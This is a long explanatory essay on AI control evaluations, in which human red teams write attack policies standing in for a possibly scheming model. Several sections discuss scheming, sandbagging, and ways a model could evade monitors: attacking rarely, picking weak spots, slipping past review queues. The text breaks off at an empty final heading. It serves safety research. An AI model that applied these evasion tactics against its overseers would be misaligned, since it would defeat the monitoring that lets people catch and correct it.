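# Human red teams as stand-ins for untrusted models in AI control evaluations

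## What a control evaluation tests and who takes part

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would prevent serious harm if the model deliberately worked against them. The evaluators assume that the model has bad intentions rather than testing whether it does. They work out an attack on its behalf and measure how often the safeguards stop it. The model is usually an AI agent, which carries out long tasks by itself, running code and using software tools while nobody reads each step.

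*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI company that uses one of its own agents for internal software work. The agent handles jobs that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. It can run code in a closed environment and read the company's code and internal chat, and it prepares the data on which the company will train other models for business partners. The agent might secretly corrupt this data so that the later models do damage elsewhere. It does too much work for staff to check all of it at an acceptable cost. Months of good work would not show that the agent is safe, because an agent with hidden aims has good reason to work well while it thinks someone may be looking.

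The company fears scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developer did not intend. An agent that openly pursues a wrong goal is not scheming, since its developers can see the problem and correct it. Neither is an agent that reacts badly to a situation without a plan. Earlier writers used the term for a strategy that a model might follow during training. Balesni and colleagues widen it to include scheming that first appears during deployment, because they think developers would respond to both in much the same way.

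Developers cannot yet reliably determine a model's goals from its internal workings, so they sort models by ability instead. An untrusted model is capable enough to do harm, and nobody can show that it isn't scheming. A trusted model is weaker, and its developers judge it very unlikely to be scheming, typically because it fails tests of the reasoning that scheming requires. The labels depend on what developers can establish about a model, so even a perfectly honest model is untrusted if it is capable enough that they cannot rule out scheming.

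### The part of the risk that the test measures

Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into three probabilities that multiply together:

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(can scheme) is the chance that the model can reason about its own situation and pursue a goal without its overseers' knowledge. P(will scheme | can scheme) is the chance that a model with this ability has unintended goals and at some point covertly acts on them. P(harm | will scheme) is the chance that this scheming leads to an outcome the developer considers unacceptable. Balesni and colleagues warn that estimates of these probabilities made with current methods would very likely be miscalibrated. The formula is mainly useful for separating different kinds of evidence.

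| Factor | What would make it small | Where the evidence comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(can scheme) | The model lacks the reasoning that scheming takes | Tests of that reasoning |
| P(will scheme, given that it can) | The model has no hidden goals, or would give itself away before deployment | Staged temptations; research on how training shapes goals |
| P(harm, given that it schemes), with no safeguards in place | The model is too weak to do the damage | Tests of its ability to do harm, such as sabotage |
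| P(harm, given that it schemes), with safeguards in place | The safeguards stop the attempt | Control evaluations |

The imagined company tries these arguments in turn (all its results are invented for illustration). The agent does well on most tests of its ability to scheme visibly in its written output, so the company cannot claim that the agent is unable to scheme. When testers tell the agent to corrupt the data in a simulated workplace, it succeeds about half the time, so the company cannot claim that the agent is too weak to do harm.

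Tests with honeypots, or staged temptations, go better. Testers put the agent in 1,000 situations where a model with hidden goals would see a chance to advance them, and it behaves safely in 99.9% of cases. Balesni and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence, because a scheming model might recognise the staging, or believe in the opportunity and still think it too risky. It might also act on only one good opportunity in 10,000, in which case it would probably pass any test of this size and still have chances to act over a long deployment. The company's remaining option is to estimate the chance of harm with its safeguards switched on, which it does through a control evaluation.

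Suppose a company treats it as certain that its agent can scheme, judges the chance that it will to be 0.1, and uses a control evaluation to estimate a 0.02 chance of harm if it does. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.002. The 0.1 is a judgement about the agent's goals, and a company that distrusts that judgement can replace it with 1 and treat 0.02 as a ceiling on the risk. The main attraction of the method is that this ceiling doesn't depend on the model's goals. It does require that the attack used in the evaluation was about as good as the model's own would have been, because a weak attack would also produce a low figure.

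A control evaluation tests the safeguards, so its result, good or bad, is not evidence of whether the model is honest or scheming.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the agents that AI companies run internally, uses a similar division. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). It judged that the agents of that period plausibly had all three. METR's "opportunity" is very nearly what a control evaluation measures. The two schemes do not match exactly, because METR's "means" covers the power to do damage, which Balesni and colleagues include in the chance of harm given scheming.

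### Who takes part

A control evaluation sets a blue team against a red team. The blue team designs and defends the control measures being tested: monitoring of what the model does, limits on what it can reach, and human review. The red team devises attacks on behalf of the untrusted model. It usually consists of people, because evaluators could not rely on a model with hidden aims to show its best attack.

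The red team produces an attack policy, a full rule for how the model behaves in the test, including when it attacks and when it works honestly. The policy includes honest work because a scheming model would not attack at every turn. It would do its job, look cooperative, and wait until the risk of detection was low or the gain from attacking was large. A policy of constant attack would make the safeguards look better than they are. During the test, either a person or a model following a policy written by a person stands in for the scheming model.

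To avoid causing real harm during the test, the teams agree on a proxy outcome, a harmless event that counts as the real harm. For example, deleting dummy data can count as destroying real records. For the company above, the proxy could be a corrupted entry in a dataset that nobody will use to train a model. The basic safety score is how often attacks reach the proxy outcome without being stopped, but a full evaluation also has to track how much useful work the safeguards still allow.

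Balesni and colleagues add a judge and set out a procedure for all three parties. The blue team first describes its control measures and argues that they would work. The red team then proposes a failure it thinks the model could still cause, along with an attack strategy and a test. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair. The judge decides whether the failure would be serious enough to invalidate the company's case for deployment, whether the test is a good check for that failure, and whether the attack is fair. If any answer is no, the red team must propose something else.

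Once the judge accepts a proposal, the red team runs the test. If the control measures work, the teams move on to the next proposal; if they fail, the blue team has to change them and a new round begins. In the imagined company, the first two sets of measures fail and the judge accepts the third. The process ends when the red team has no further proposal that the judge will accept, and it can start again after deployment if the red team thinks of a new attack. Balesni and colleagues presented this process as an outline that nobody had tried extensively, and they expected it to need adapting.

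### How it differs from ordinary red teaming

"Red teaming" has an older and more common meaning in AI, in which people act as hostile users and try to get a model to help with something it should refuse, such as making a weapon. The model is the target, and its refusals are part of the defence. The concern is misuse, which Balesni and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

In a control evaluation, the red team plays the model and tries to get past the monitors, access limits and reviewers around it. The red team decides what to attempt, so the model's own tendency to behave well doesn't affect the result. This is more like testing a bank against a dishonest employee than against a burglar, because the adversary already has a password and legitimate work to do. Even if a model refuses every dangerous request from outsiders, its safeguards could still fail badly if it acted against its own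 developer.

Balesni and colleagues also describe honeypots as red teaming, which adds to the confusion. In a honeypot, people write the situation, and the result is what the model chooses to do. In a control evaluation, the attack policy fixes that choice beforehand. *Control Evaluations*, a chapter in an online textbook on AI safety, separates the tests along the same lines. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, propensity evaluations measure what it tends to do, and control evaluations measure whether safeguards still work when a model tries to defeat them. In practice, people replace a hypothetical question about a scheming model with one they can answer by experiment, which is whether their red team can build something that gets past the safeguards.

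### The stand-in adversary in nuclear security

Security exercises have long used hired opponents in place of real ones. In American war games of the early 1960s, a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. The closest parallel to a control evaluation is probably the mock attack on a nuclear power plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has carried out these "force-on-force" inspections since 1991. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, a plant's owner must be able to repel the adversary officially described in the "design basis threat". A staff paper that the NRC prepared for its 2026 review of the programme describes the routine. Inspectors spend a week touring the site, running table-top drills and drafting scenarios, which a mock adversary force turns into detailed missions and rehearses. In the two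 weeks before the exercise, the plant may challenge anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The attackers then come with blank-firing weapons and laser equipment, while a second guard force keeps the real plant secure, as NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains. The defence fails if the attackers simulate destroying or compromising every component in a chosen set of equipment. This simulated damage serves as a proxy outcome, and the plant's right to object resembles the blue team's in a control evaluation.

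The nuclear programme has also had to decide who should play the attacker. Before September 2001 plant operators often drew the mock force partly from their own guards, and the NRC found the results inconsistent. It now trains the force to a common standard and keeps it separate from the guards it attacks. Even so, industry bodies administer the two forces in use, so NRC inspectors and military advisers watch for conflicts of interest. The NRC staff paper defends the exercises because they still reveal weaknesses that do not show up in a plant's security plans, but the commissioners voted in April 2026 to hand more of the work to the plants. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC will stop leading the drills by 2028 and observe exercises that the operators run, although it will still choose the target. NRC's *Backgrounder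 on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) adds that the agency keeps the power to review and approve scenarios. Nuclear News also reports that the NRC will drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which an NRC official blamed for a win-or-lose mentality. An AI company could hardly base a deployment decision on a control evaluation without such a verdict. The comparison also has a more basic limit, because the mock attackers at a power plant are people imitating other people, whereas a red team in a control evaluation imitates a model whose abilities may differ from its own.

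Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the AI version in 2023, and Balesni and colleagues and *The Oversight Game* (2025) both cite their work as its source. It remained largely a research method for some time, and the textbook chapter *Control Evaluations* notes that the leading AI companies had yet to make much use of it. Related exercises have since taken place inside those companies. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October it reported that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

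## The case for letting people write the attack

Greenblatt and his colleague Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research set out the case for putting people in the model's place in January 2024, in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A scheming model would behave well whenever it thought its developers might be testing it, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety.
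2. The developer should therefore assume that the model wants to do harm, and test only whether it could.
3. A scheming model could also hide its abilities, so the developer can't rely on it to volunteer its best attack.
4. People hired to find attacks have no such reason to hold back, so they should devise the attack.
5. If these people are at least as good as the model at finding attacks, and their best attack fails, the model's own attack would probably fail too.

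### Assuming the worst about the model's intentions

Doubt about a model's good behaviour is hard to remove, even with more training. In Filan's interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), Greenblatt pointed out that if testers catch a model misbehaving and train it until it stops, the training might have given it better goals or only taught it to hide the old ones. He said nobody knows exactly how models represent intentions, so it is unclear whether even an obvious improvement, such as training on better feedback, makes hostile intentions more or less likely. Shlegeris concluded that, with the technology of the time, it was far easier to assume the model was scheming and try to stay safe anyway.

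Redwood Research compares AI control to the way a company guards against disloyal staff. Making sure that no employee is compromised is too hard, so a company that takes security seriously assumes that someone is. Its security team can then work on locks, permissions and records, which are easier to reason about than loyalty.

Once the developer assumes that the model intends to attack, only its abilities are left to test. Greenblatt and Shlegeris regard an ordinary test of dangerous abilities as a control evaluation in which the developer has no safeguards.

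Ability tests are vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Balesni and colleagues describe preventing this in very capable models as an open research problem. A scheming model asked for its best attack could offer a mediocre one and save the better one for later.

People therefore supply the plan, but in most evaluations the untrusted model still carries it out, after the red team has trained or instructed it to. Shlegeris explains why in Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*. A developer can measure fairly well how good a model is at, say, writing subtly flawed code. The developer trains the model on many examples with checkable answers, which makes sandbagging difficult, and then tests it on new ones. Planning is much harder to measure. Defeating a set of safeguards may take only a few insights, and once the model has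 learned those in training, there may be no others left to test it on. So Redwood assumes that the model is a very good planner, rather than trying to measure how well it plans, and has people do the planning.

The red team is supposed to look for the best plan an AI could follow, rather than act like an evil AI. Greenblatt told Filan that he preferred this to guessing which plans an AI would produce. Cryptographers likewise look for the most effective attack on a cipher and ignore the psychology of potential attackers. This makes the red team's job easier in one respect, because it doesn't have to predict what the model would do, only find an attack that works at least as well.

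### Why the red team's advantages should make the result cautious

The most doubtful part of the argument is the assumption that people can find attacks as good as the model's. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to demonstrate this, and they are unsure whether it could hold at all for sufficiently capable models. They list four forms of help, available to the red team but not to the model, that made the assumption plausible for the models of late 2024. If these advantages are real, the red team should succeed more often than the model would, so a developer who relies on the red team's success rate will err on the side of caution.

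A red team can run an attack, see why it failed and improve it, whereas a failed attempt would probably expose a model in deployment. Redwood Research adds that even a model that escapes notice may learn little from a failure, since it may not remember the attempt. Retrying can make success much more likely. Suppose there are ten plausible attacks, and each independently has a 10% chance of being one that works. A model that has to choose one without trying it succeeds 10% of the time, while a red team that can try all ten finds at least one that works about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The red team's advantage is smaller where failed attempts go unnoticed, which Balesni and colleagues say could happen for a significant time under some safeguards.

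The red team also knows the safeguards, because it can read the company's security procedures. A model without this knowledge has to guess, and its only attempt might fail because of a measure it didn't know about. Shlegeris is reluctant to count on that ignorance. In Redwood Research's account, a model could learn a good deal about its developer from news reports and published papers in its training data. The developer might also train it on internal information to make it better at its job, and it might work out the remaining details for itself. Shlegeris compares the assumption of full knowledge to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. As he says, the comparison is imperfect, because developers may have more control over what their models learn than governments have over what foreign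 spies learn. Balesni and colleagues recommend that developers keep the details of their safeguards secret from the model. An evaluation with a fully informed red team doesn't measure the benefit of this secrecy, so any benefit is an extra margin of safety.

The third advantage Balesni and colleagues list is that a human red team can use tools the model doesn't have, such as a search engine. The agent in their imagined company lacks unrestricted internet access, so it could not look up a technical detail in the middle of an attack. This advantage largely disappears if the agent is allowed to browse the web.

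Finally, the red team can get help from trusted AI models. A scheming model could hardly ask them for the same help without risking exposure. But this is probably the weakest of the four reasons to call the result cautious. Balesni and colleagues propose it to narrow the gap between people and models with superhuman abilities, so its main purpose is to make up for a weakness in the red team. Trusted models can speed up the search, but they may not produce an idea that only a stronger model would have had.

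Redwood Research also argues that the model would have less time to think than the red team. Language models in early 2024 could do only a little step-by-step reasoning without writing it out. If developers monitored the written reasoning for signs of a plot, a model would have had to devise its attack almost immediately, while the red team could work on it together for a long time.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris claim these advantages only for the first models useful enough to reduce the risk from later ones, for example by greatly speeding up safety research, and not for arbitrarily powerful AI. Even for those early models, if an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, they would guess that the real chance was more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation might have gone wrong. For example, the red team might have missed a good attack, or the model might have sandbagged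 successfully. The advantages raise the estimated risk and these possible failures lower it, and only experiments comparing people with models could show which effect is larger.

### What Redwood gives the red team and what it withholds

Shlegeris lists several assumptions that Redwood makes in the model's favour in its evaluations. Redwood assumes that the model always tries to get around the safeguards, knows exactly which ones are in use, and has a good idea of the jobs it will receive. It also assumes that the model plans very well without leaving any readable trace, that all its copies follow the same strategy, and that it can attack at a precisely chosen rate, even one as low as 1 job in 10,000.

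The test reflects these assumptions in what it allows the red team to know, use and retry while preparing its attack. According to Redwood Research, the red team may study the range of inputs the model will face, try its attacks repeatedly against the trusted model that acts as monitor, and use game theory to calculate how often to attack. It is not allowed to see the specific inputs used in the evaluation.

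If the red team had those inputs, it could write a polished attack for each one by hand, and the result would reflect how well people carry out attacks. Without them, the team has to produce an attack policy that can handle jobs the team has never seen. In the imagined company, the red team could practise corrupting any number of invoice datasets, but the evaluation would use new ones. The model would have to adapt the plan to each new dataset, and if it did so clumsily, the safeguards would do better in the evaluation.

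Redwood therefore assumes that the model is good at planning attacks, but measures how well it carries them out. In Redwood's first control experiments, the attack policy sometimes wrote code with a hidden flaw that got past every safeguard. An evaluator who assumed perfect execution would have scored the safeguards at zero, because at least one successful attack existed. Redwood instead measured how often the policy's attacks succeeded and treated that proportion as a cautious estimate of the risk. Shlegeris now regrets the broad name "control evaluation" and proposes "black-box plan-conservative control evaluation" for this version. It is "black-box" because it relies on what the model can do and uses almost nothing about its internal workings.

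### Whether the allowances exaggerate the danger

A red team with this much help may succeed where no real model would. The developer might then shelve a useful model that was safe enough to deploy, or pay for safeguards it didn't need.

Shlegeris himself supplies some of the best evidence for this objection. He cites a study in which the researchers needed a complicated numerical calculation on graphics processors to find the best rate of attack for a scheming model. He calls it "basically absurd" to think that a model could solve the same problem in its head. He also worries that a red team could use automated search to give the attack more skill than any realistic model would have. A test that assumes a brilliant, well-coordinated schemer underestimates safeguards that would work well against a model that plans badly or can't coordinate with its copies. A developer that followed such tests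 alone would neglect some cheap and useful measures.

The company's third set of safeguards in Balesni and colleagues' imagined evaluation includes detectors that read the agent's internal activity. Giving the red team full control over that activity would make the test as cautious as possible, but they expect that it would reject even safe and effective safeguards and that the blue team could never win. They therefore withhold this control and have the company test separately whether the detectors still work in unfamiliar conditions. As a result, the safety claim also depends on a second test that no adversary took part in.

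Shlegeris's main reply is that the assumptions might be true. He thinks a very intelligent person who knows mathematics and game theory could often take less than an hour to find a near-optimal strategy against the safeguards he expects. A model would only need to do an equivalent amount of hidden reasoning. Training against scheming could make matters worse, because it will tend to eliminate the clumsy schemers and leave the competent ones. Safeguards that work under these assumptions will also work against a weaker opponent.

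He also argues that the assumptions are very hard to test, so a developer could not easily replace them with measurements. One assumption, for example, is that a model can attack at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. A developer could test this by training a model to fail at that rate, but a neural network can represent this behaviour easily, so the training would probably teach the skill that the developer wanted to measure. Without the training, the model could hide the skill. Shlegeris expects that if developers were allowed to argue that their models lacked such skills, many of the arguments would be flawed. A company could run several weak experiments and report the one that happened to look safe. A fixed set of cautious assumptions leaves less room for this, and he hoped it would also give regulators a standard that was hard to game.

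Shlegeris also writes that planning has to be less than fully cautious somewhere, because otherwise there is nothing to plan. He is answering people who want more caution than he does, and who would not build or deploy any very capable model that might be dangerously misaligned. He thinks using such models under control is more achievable in the political conditions he expects. His remark explains why Redwood stops short of assuming perfect execution, but it doesn't answer the objection above, because it doesn't show that the assumptions Redwood does make are reasonable.

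He doubts that most of the risk comes from situations where all the cautious assumptions hold, since the first dangerous models may be less competent and consistent than those assumptions require. He thinks about half of control research should use the assumptions, and he was less enthusiastic about them when he wrote than a year earlier. The main reason was political. Cautious assumptions help most when AI companies make clear, checkable arguments that their models pose no catastrophic risk, and he no longer thought companies were very likely to do that. For dangerously capable models, he would still do most of the work under these assumptions, then use judgement to give extra weight to safeguards that the tests undervalue.

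The reply works better when the safeguards succeed than when they fail. If they stop a red team with all this help, the developer has learned something useful, even if the assumptions were too harsh. But if the red team gets through, the developer cannot tell from the score alone whether a real model could have done the same or whether the allowances made the difference, which makes it hard to decide whether to shelve a useful model.

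### The same choice in misuse testing

Developers also use testers in place of an absent adversary when they check their defences against human misuse, and giving the testers generous allowances is easier to justify there. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that wants to know how much effort a novice would need to get dangerous help from an AI assistant, with a novice defined as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Hired testers and members of the public competing for rewards take the novice's place, and the developer records how many harmful requests they fulfil and how long it takes them.

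The testers get at least as much access as a real novice would have. They can use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will. They can also tackle the requests in any order, although a real misuser would need the answers in a particular sequence. Because the testers cannot break the law, experts adjust the results to account for illegal methods that real misusers could use to get around an account ban.

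Clymer and colleagues also show that tests can be more or less cautious. The developer can keep the correct answers from the testers and penalise wrong submissions, which is closest to real life. It can keep the answers back but allow submissions without penalty at a limited rate, as in the example. Or it can tell the testers in advance what information they are trying to extract, which makes their job easiest and the result most cautious. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily, so the objection to Redwood's allowances also applies to misuse testing.

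A developer can know more about a novice attacker than about an untrusted model. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper has a description of the novice and can hire people whose record shows they are better at evading safeguards. A control red team has no such description of the untrusted model, which may be better than any person at some parts of the attack. This is one reason to consider training a model to play the attacker instead.

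Retrying also gives a control red team an advantage over the scheming model it stands in for, because a model that failed once might never get a second chance. Misuse testers who retry are only matching human misusers, who can keep trying too and can share what works with each other. After release, outsiders looking for weaknesses will far outnumber the testers, so Clymer and colleagues have the testing continue throughout deployment and give the developer a month to respond when the estimated risk approaches its limit.

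## How a written strategy becomes model behaviour

A red team's strategy usually starts as a sentence or two, such as "the agent could corrupt the invoice data without anyone noticing". Before evaluators can measure how well it works, they have to agree that the attack is fair and then find a way to carry it out in a realistic setting. A good strategy can become much less effective in the process. If it fails because the stand-in carried it out badly, the score looks the same as if the safeguards had stopped it.

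### Getting a proposal accepted

In the procedure that Balesni and colleagues outline, the red team has to get each attack past the blue team's objections and the judge before running it. The red team starts from a list of safety properties that it thinks the model could violate. A safety property is a condition that must hold for the deployment to be safe, such as that no corrupted entry gets into a dataset the company gives its partners. The red team then proposes a test for the most important property.

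The paper's appendix gives an example of a possible dispute between the two teams. A company uses a detector that reads a model's internal activity and stops the session if the model seems about to do something unacceptable. To show that such behaviour could go unnoticed, the red team asks for full access to the detector's workings while it prepares the attack. The blue team replies that other safeguards would keep the model from ever having such access, and the judge agrees. The red team then proposes an automated search that would still use some of this access, and the judge refuses again. Finally, the red team offers to use only the detector's decisions. The judge accepts because a deployed model could plausibly make repeated attempts too. The model couldn't learn from its failures as the red team can, but the judge considers that a reasonable safety margin.

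The red team then finds 1,000 varied cases that the detector should flag but doesn't. The blue team adds more layers of monitoring, the red team searches again without finding a convincing failure, and the judge allows the deployment. In this invented example, the company would have kept trusting a seriously flawed detector if the judge had refused the last proposal too.

When a test attack gets past the safeguards, the blue team may be tempted to block only that attack. In another of the appendix's examples, the judge notices this and gives the blue team a month to find a defence against the whole pattern. If it can't, the company must find another way to argue that the model is safe. If the red team comes up with a severe new attack after deployment, the judge can pause or restrict the deployment immediately or wait for the result of a new test.

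### Building a setting where the attack is possible

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) applies control evaluations to models that might manipulate the people they work with. It follows an earlier outline with five phases: the evaluators specify the control measures, build an imitation of the deployment, construct a "model substitute" to stand in for the scheming model, run the test, and extrapolate from the results to the real deployment.

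The stand-in must have a chance to do the harm in question. Joshua Clymer makes this point in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*. If evaluators are worried about attacks hidden in a particular type of file, they need tasks that involve that type of file. A general collection of office tasks might include no such files, and the safeguards would then pass without being tested against the attack.

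Researchers usually build the setting from two kinds of task. Redwood Research's *BashArena and Control Setting Design* defines main tasks as the work the AI is supposed to do and side tasks as the security failures a malicious AI might cause. In one example from *Introducing ControlArena*, which presents a software library for these experiments, the main task is to update a cloud service's configuration and the side task is to weaken the service's security. The setting also includes the codebase, the tools, and ways to score both the legitimate work and the attack.

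UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says the main tasks in a good setting should be ones that the most capable models do reasonably well and weaker models do much worse. Otherwise the blue team could avoid the untrusted model by giving all the work to a trusted one. It also says the side task shouldn't require any tool that the main task doesn't need. If it did, the blue team could flag every use of that tool, and safeguards that did well in the test might do badly in a deployment where harmful and honest actions use the same tools.

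Some strategies are hard to stage. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* notes that evaluators may be unable to test blackmail, bribery or coercion on human participants, who need protection throughout the study. A judge could therefore accept that such an attack is a serious threat without having a direct test of it.

### Who carries out the attack

The simplest method is to tell the untrusted model what to do. ControlArena lets the red team explicitly instruct the model to attempt sabotage. The test uses the same model that the company plans to deploy, and the model has to fit the plan to each job, so the result reflects its real skill and mistakes. But the method depends on the model's cooperation. If the model refuses because of its safety training, the run ends without harm even though no safeguard did anything. A scheming model might accept the instruction and deliberately make a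 poor attempt. Even a willing model may misunderstand the plan.

The red team can reduce these problems by training the model to carry out the plan. Balesni and colleagues imagine a company whose red team may both instruct the agent and fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a narrow set of examples. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, the red team typically fine-tunes the substitute to use the team's strategies "under appropriate circumstances", so the training has to cover when to attack as well as how. People still choose the strategy, unlike in proposals where a model learns its own.

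Training makes refusal less likely and sandbagging harder, but evaluators still have to check that the training worked. When the imagined company tests whether its agent can do harm, it fine-tunes the model on a random half of the tests and scores it on the other half, so the model can't do well just by memorising examples. The company also looks for early signs that the model could resist the training.

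The drawback of fine-tuning is that the trained model differs slightly from the one the company will deploy. Fine-tuning might teach the model a skill it wouldn't otherwise have, which would make the attack look too dangerous. It might also make the model's ordinary work worse or give it a peculiar style. A monitor could then detect the model by traits that a real schemer wouldn't have, which would make the safeguards look too good. Clymer says that a simple description of control evaluations hides practical difficulties, including the question of how the red team may modify the model. The textbook chapter *Control Evaluations* adds that training a model to attack and to hide its intent is itself risky, and recommends closed test environments and limited internet access.

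A third option is for a person or a different model to supply the harmful step. Apollo Research did this in a pilot test of Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether an AI agent's next action should go ahead. Apollo inserted failures of different severity into real coding sessions. With this method, evaluators know exactly where the harmful step is and how bad it is, and the surrounding work is real. They also avoid refusals and sandbagging, since nobody asks the untrusted model to attack.

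Inserting a harmful step written by a person is an efficient way to test whether a monitor recognises a given kind of harm. It doesn't show whether the untrusted model could have produced that step, or what it would have done next. The step may also fit badly with the work around it, which gives the monitor a clue that a real attack might not. But a skilled person might write something subtler than the model could, so the test can either overstate or understate how well the monitor would catch the model's own attacks.

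A person can also act throughout, with no untrusted model involved. The exercises that METR reported at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 come close to this, since experts spent weeks looking for vulnerabilities in the companies' real monitoring systems. They could follow up anything unexpected, which would be hard with a fixed set of tasks. But this approach doesn't measure the model's abilities. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, David Rein, a METR researcher placed inside Anthropic, identified several weaknesses that models could exploit but found the leading models "comically bad" at key parts of the process. Anthropic still has good reason to fix these weaknesses, but it can't use a person's success rate to estimate the model's.

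The right method depends on what the developer wants to claim. To estimate the chance that a particular model would do harm if it were scheming, evaluators need the model itself to carry out the attack, after being instructed or trained to do so. If they only want to know whether a monitor can recognise a harmful action, they can insert the action themselves, which is much less work.

### Honest work and the choice of when to attack

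Suppose a model receives 100 jobs. The safeguards would miss an attack 10% of the time on 95 of them and 80% of the time on the other five. If the model attacks on a job picked at random, it succeeds 13.5% of the time (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 80%). If it works honestly until one of those five jobs comes up and attacks only then, it succeeds 80% of the time. An evaluation that made the model attack on every job and averaged the results would give 13.5%, which understates the risk from a model that waits.

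Constant attacks would also expose the model quickly. Balesni and colleagues imagine a company whose first set of safeguards includes a monitor that ranks the agent's outputs by how suspicious they look, and people review the top 0.5%. If a reviewer recognises one attack, the company shuts the deployment down, discards the new datasets and investigates those already in use. Attacking on every job would fill the review queue with attacks, giving reviewers many chances to recognise one. A single attack would be much more likely to go unreviewed.

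The attack policy therefore needs a rule for telling good opportunities from bad ones, and either the red team or the model has to apply it. If the red team marks the five weak spots by hand, the evaluators are assuming that the model could have found them. If the model has to find them, its misjudgements lower the score, as they would in a real deployment. A red team that hasn't seen the test jobs can't mark their weak spots by hand, so it has to write a rule that works on new jobs.

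The test also needs honest work, because if every job contained an attack, a monitor could get a perfect record by flagging everything, and such a monitor would be useless in a real company. In BashArena, a control setting that Redwood Research built, the safeguards have to stop the side tasks without hurting the performance of an honest policy, under which the model does only the main tasks. The evaluators run the honest policy and the attack policy against the same safeguards. When the attack policy does honest work, that work should be about as good as the model's normal work, or the monitor could learn to recognise the stand-in by its poor quality.

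### Running the attack with the safeguards off

When an attack fails in the test, the safeguards may have stopped it, or it may never have had a chance of working. To find out which, evaluators can run the same attack policy on the same tasks with the safeguards switched off. If the attack still fails, the first failure is not evidence that the safeguards work.

The imagined company's agent corrupted the data about half the time in the earlier test without safeguards, and that rate can serve as a baseline. If the agent corrupts the data much less often with the safeguards on, they probably caused much of the drop.

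Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much a run of failures should change an evaluator's mind. Kaur is writing about tests that try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, but the same reasoning works for safeguards. Take two hypotheses: either the safeguards do nothing, or they stop 98% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the safeguards do nothing, and q₀ the chance if they stop 98%. After n attempts with no success, the evaluator should multiply the odds that the safeguards do nothing by

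((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

A result of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The safeguards-off run supplies q₁, since it shows how often the attack works when nothing blocks it. The table gives the result for ten failed attempts in three illustrative cases.

| Success rate with safeguards off (q₁) | Success rate if they stop 98% (q₀) | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.82 |
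| 50% | 1% | 0.001 |

If an attack normally works half the time, ten failures lower the odds that the safeguards are useless, against the alternative, by a factor of about 900. If it normally works 2% of the time, ten failures barely change those odds. This calculation assumes the attempts are roughly independent. They may not be if all ten follow one plan on similar jobs, because a single misunderstanding could spoil all of them.

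The check is only useful if both runs use the same attack. A blunt attack may work half the time when nobody is watching, while a careful version meant to look like ordinary work succeeds much less often. Part of that drop is still an effect of the safeguards, since they force the attacker to be careful. But if the careful version never works under any conditions, the test hasn't shown that the safeguards can detect a careful attack that would otherwise succeed.

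A similar problem affects attacks that escape notice. With the final safeguards at the imagined company, half of the undetected attacks fail because the agent makes mistakes. That matches the success rate without safeguards, but the two rates might differ in a real evaluation. The attacks that escape notice may be the most delicate ones, and the agent may fail at those more often. Evaluators should count these failures directly rather than assume the earlier rate still applies.

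### When a good plan is badly carried out

According to ZDNet Korea, Anthropic and its collaborators found in SHADE-Arena, a 2025 set of sabotage tests for AI agents, that giving models a successful strategy helped them on hard tasks but made them do worse on tasks where they already had some success. The researchers thought the plans were complex to execute and the models didn't fully understand them. The best models are now well ahead of those tested and may follow a plan more reliably. But a model can still execute a good human plan badly, so a low success rate may reflect poor execution more than strong safeguards.

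On some tasks, the models did more damage with their own approach than with the supplied plans, so a test using only the human plans would have underestimated the risk. This is a problem for the argument that a human red team makes the result cautious, which assumes that people's best plan is at least as dangerous as anything the model would think of. A plan that suits a patient human expert may be a poor fit for a model that writes code quickly but loses track of a long list of conditions.

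A model may do worse with a human-written plan than it would on its own. Evaluators can guard against this with fairly little extra work by also giving the model the harmful objective without a plan and keeping whichever version succeeds more often. If the human plan does worse, the red team can simplify it or train the model on the step it keeps getting wrong. Neither remedy rules out sandbagging, because a model that pretends to misunderstand a plan looks much like one that actually misunderstands it.

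If the model really can't carry out the plan, the low score is correct for that model but may not hold for the next one. The safeguards never had to stop the attack, so the red team should keep the plan and try it again when the company has a more capable model.

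## How safety and usefulness are scored

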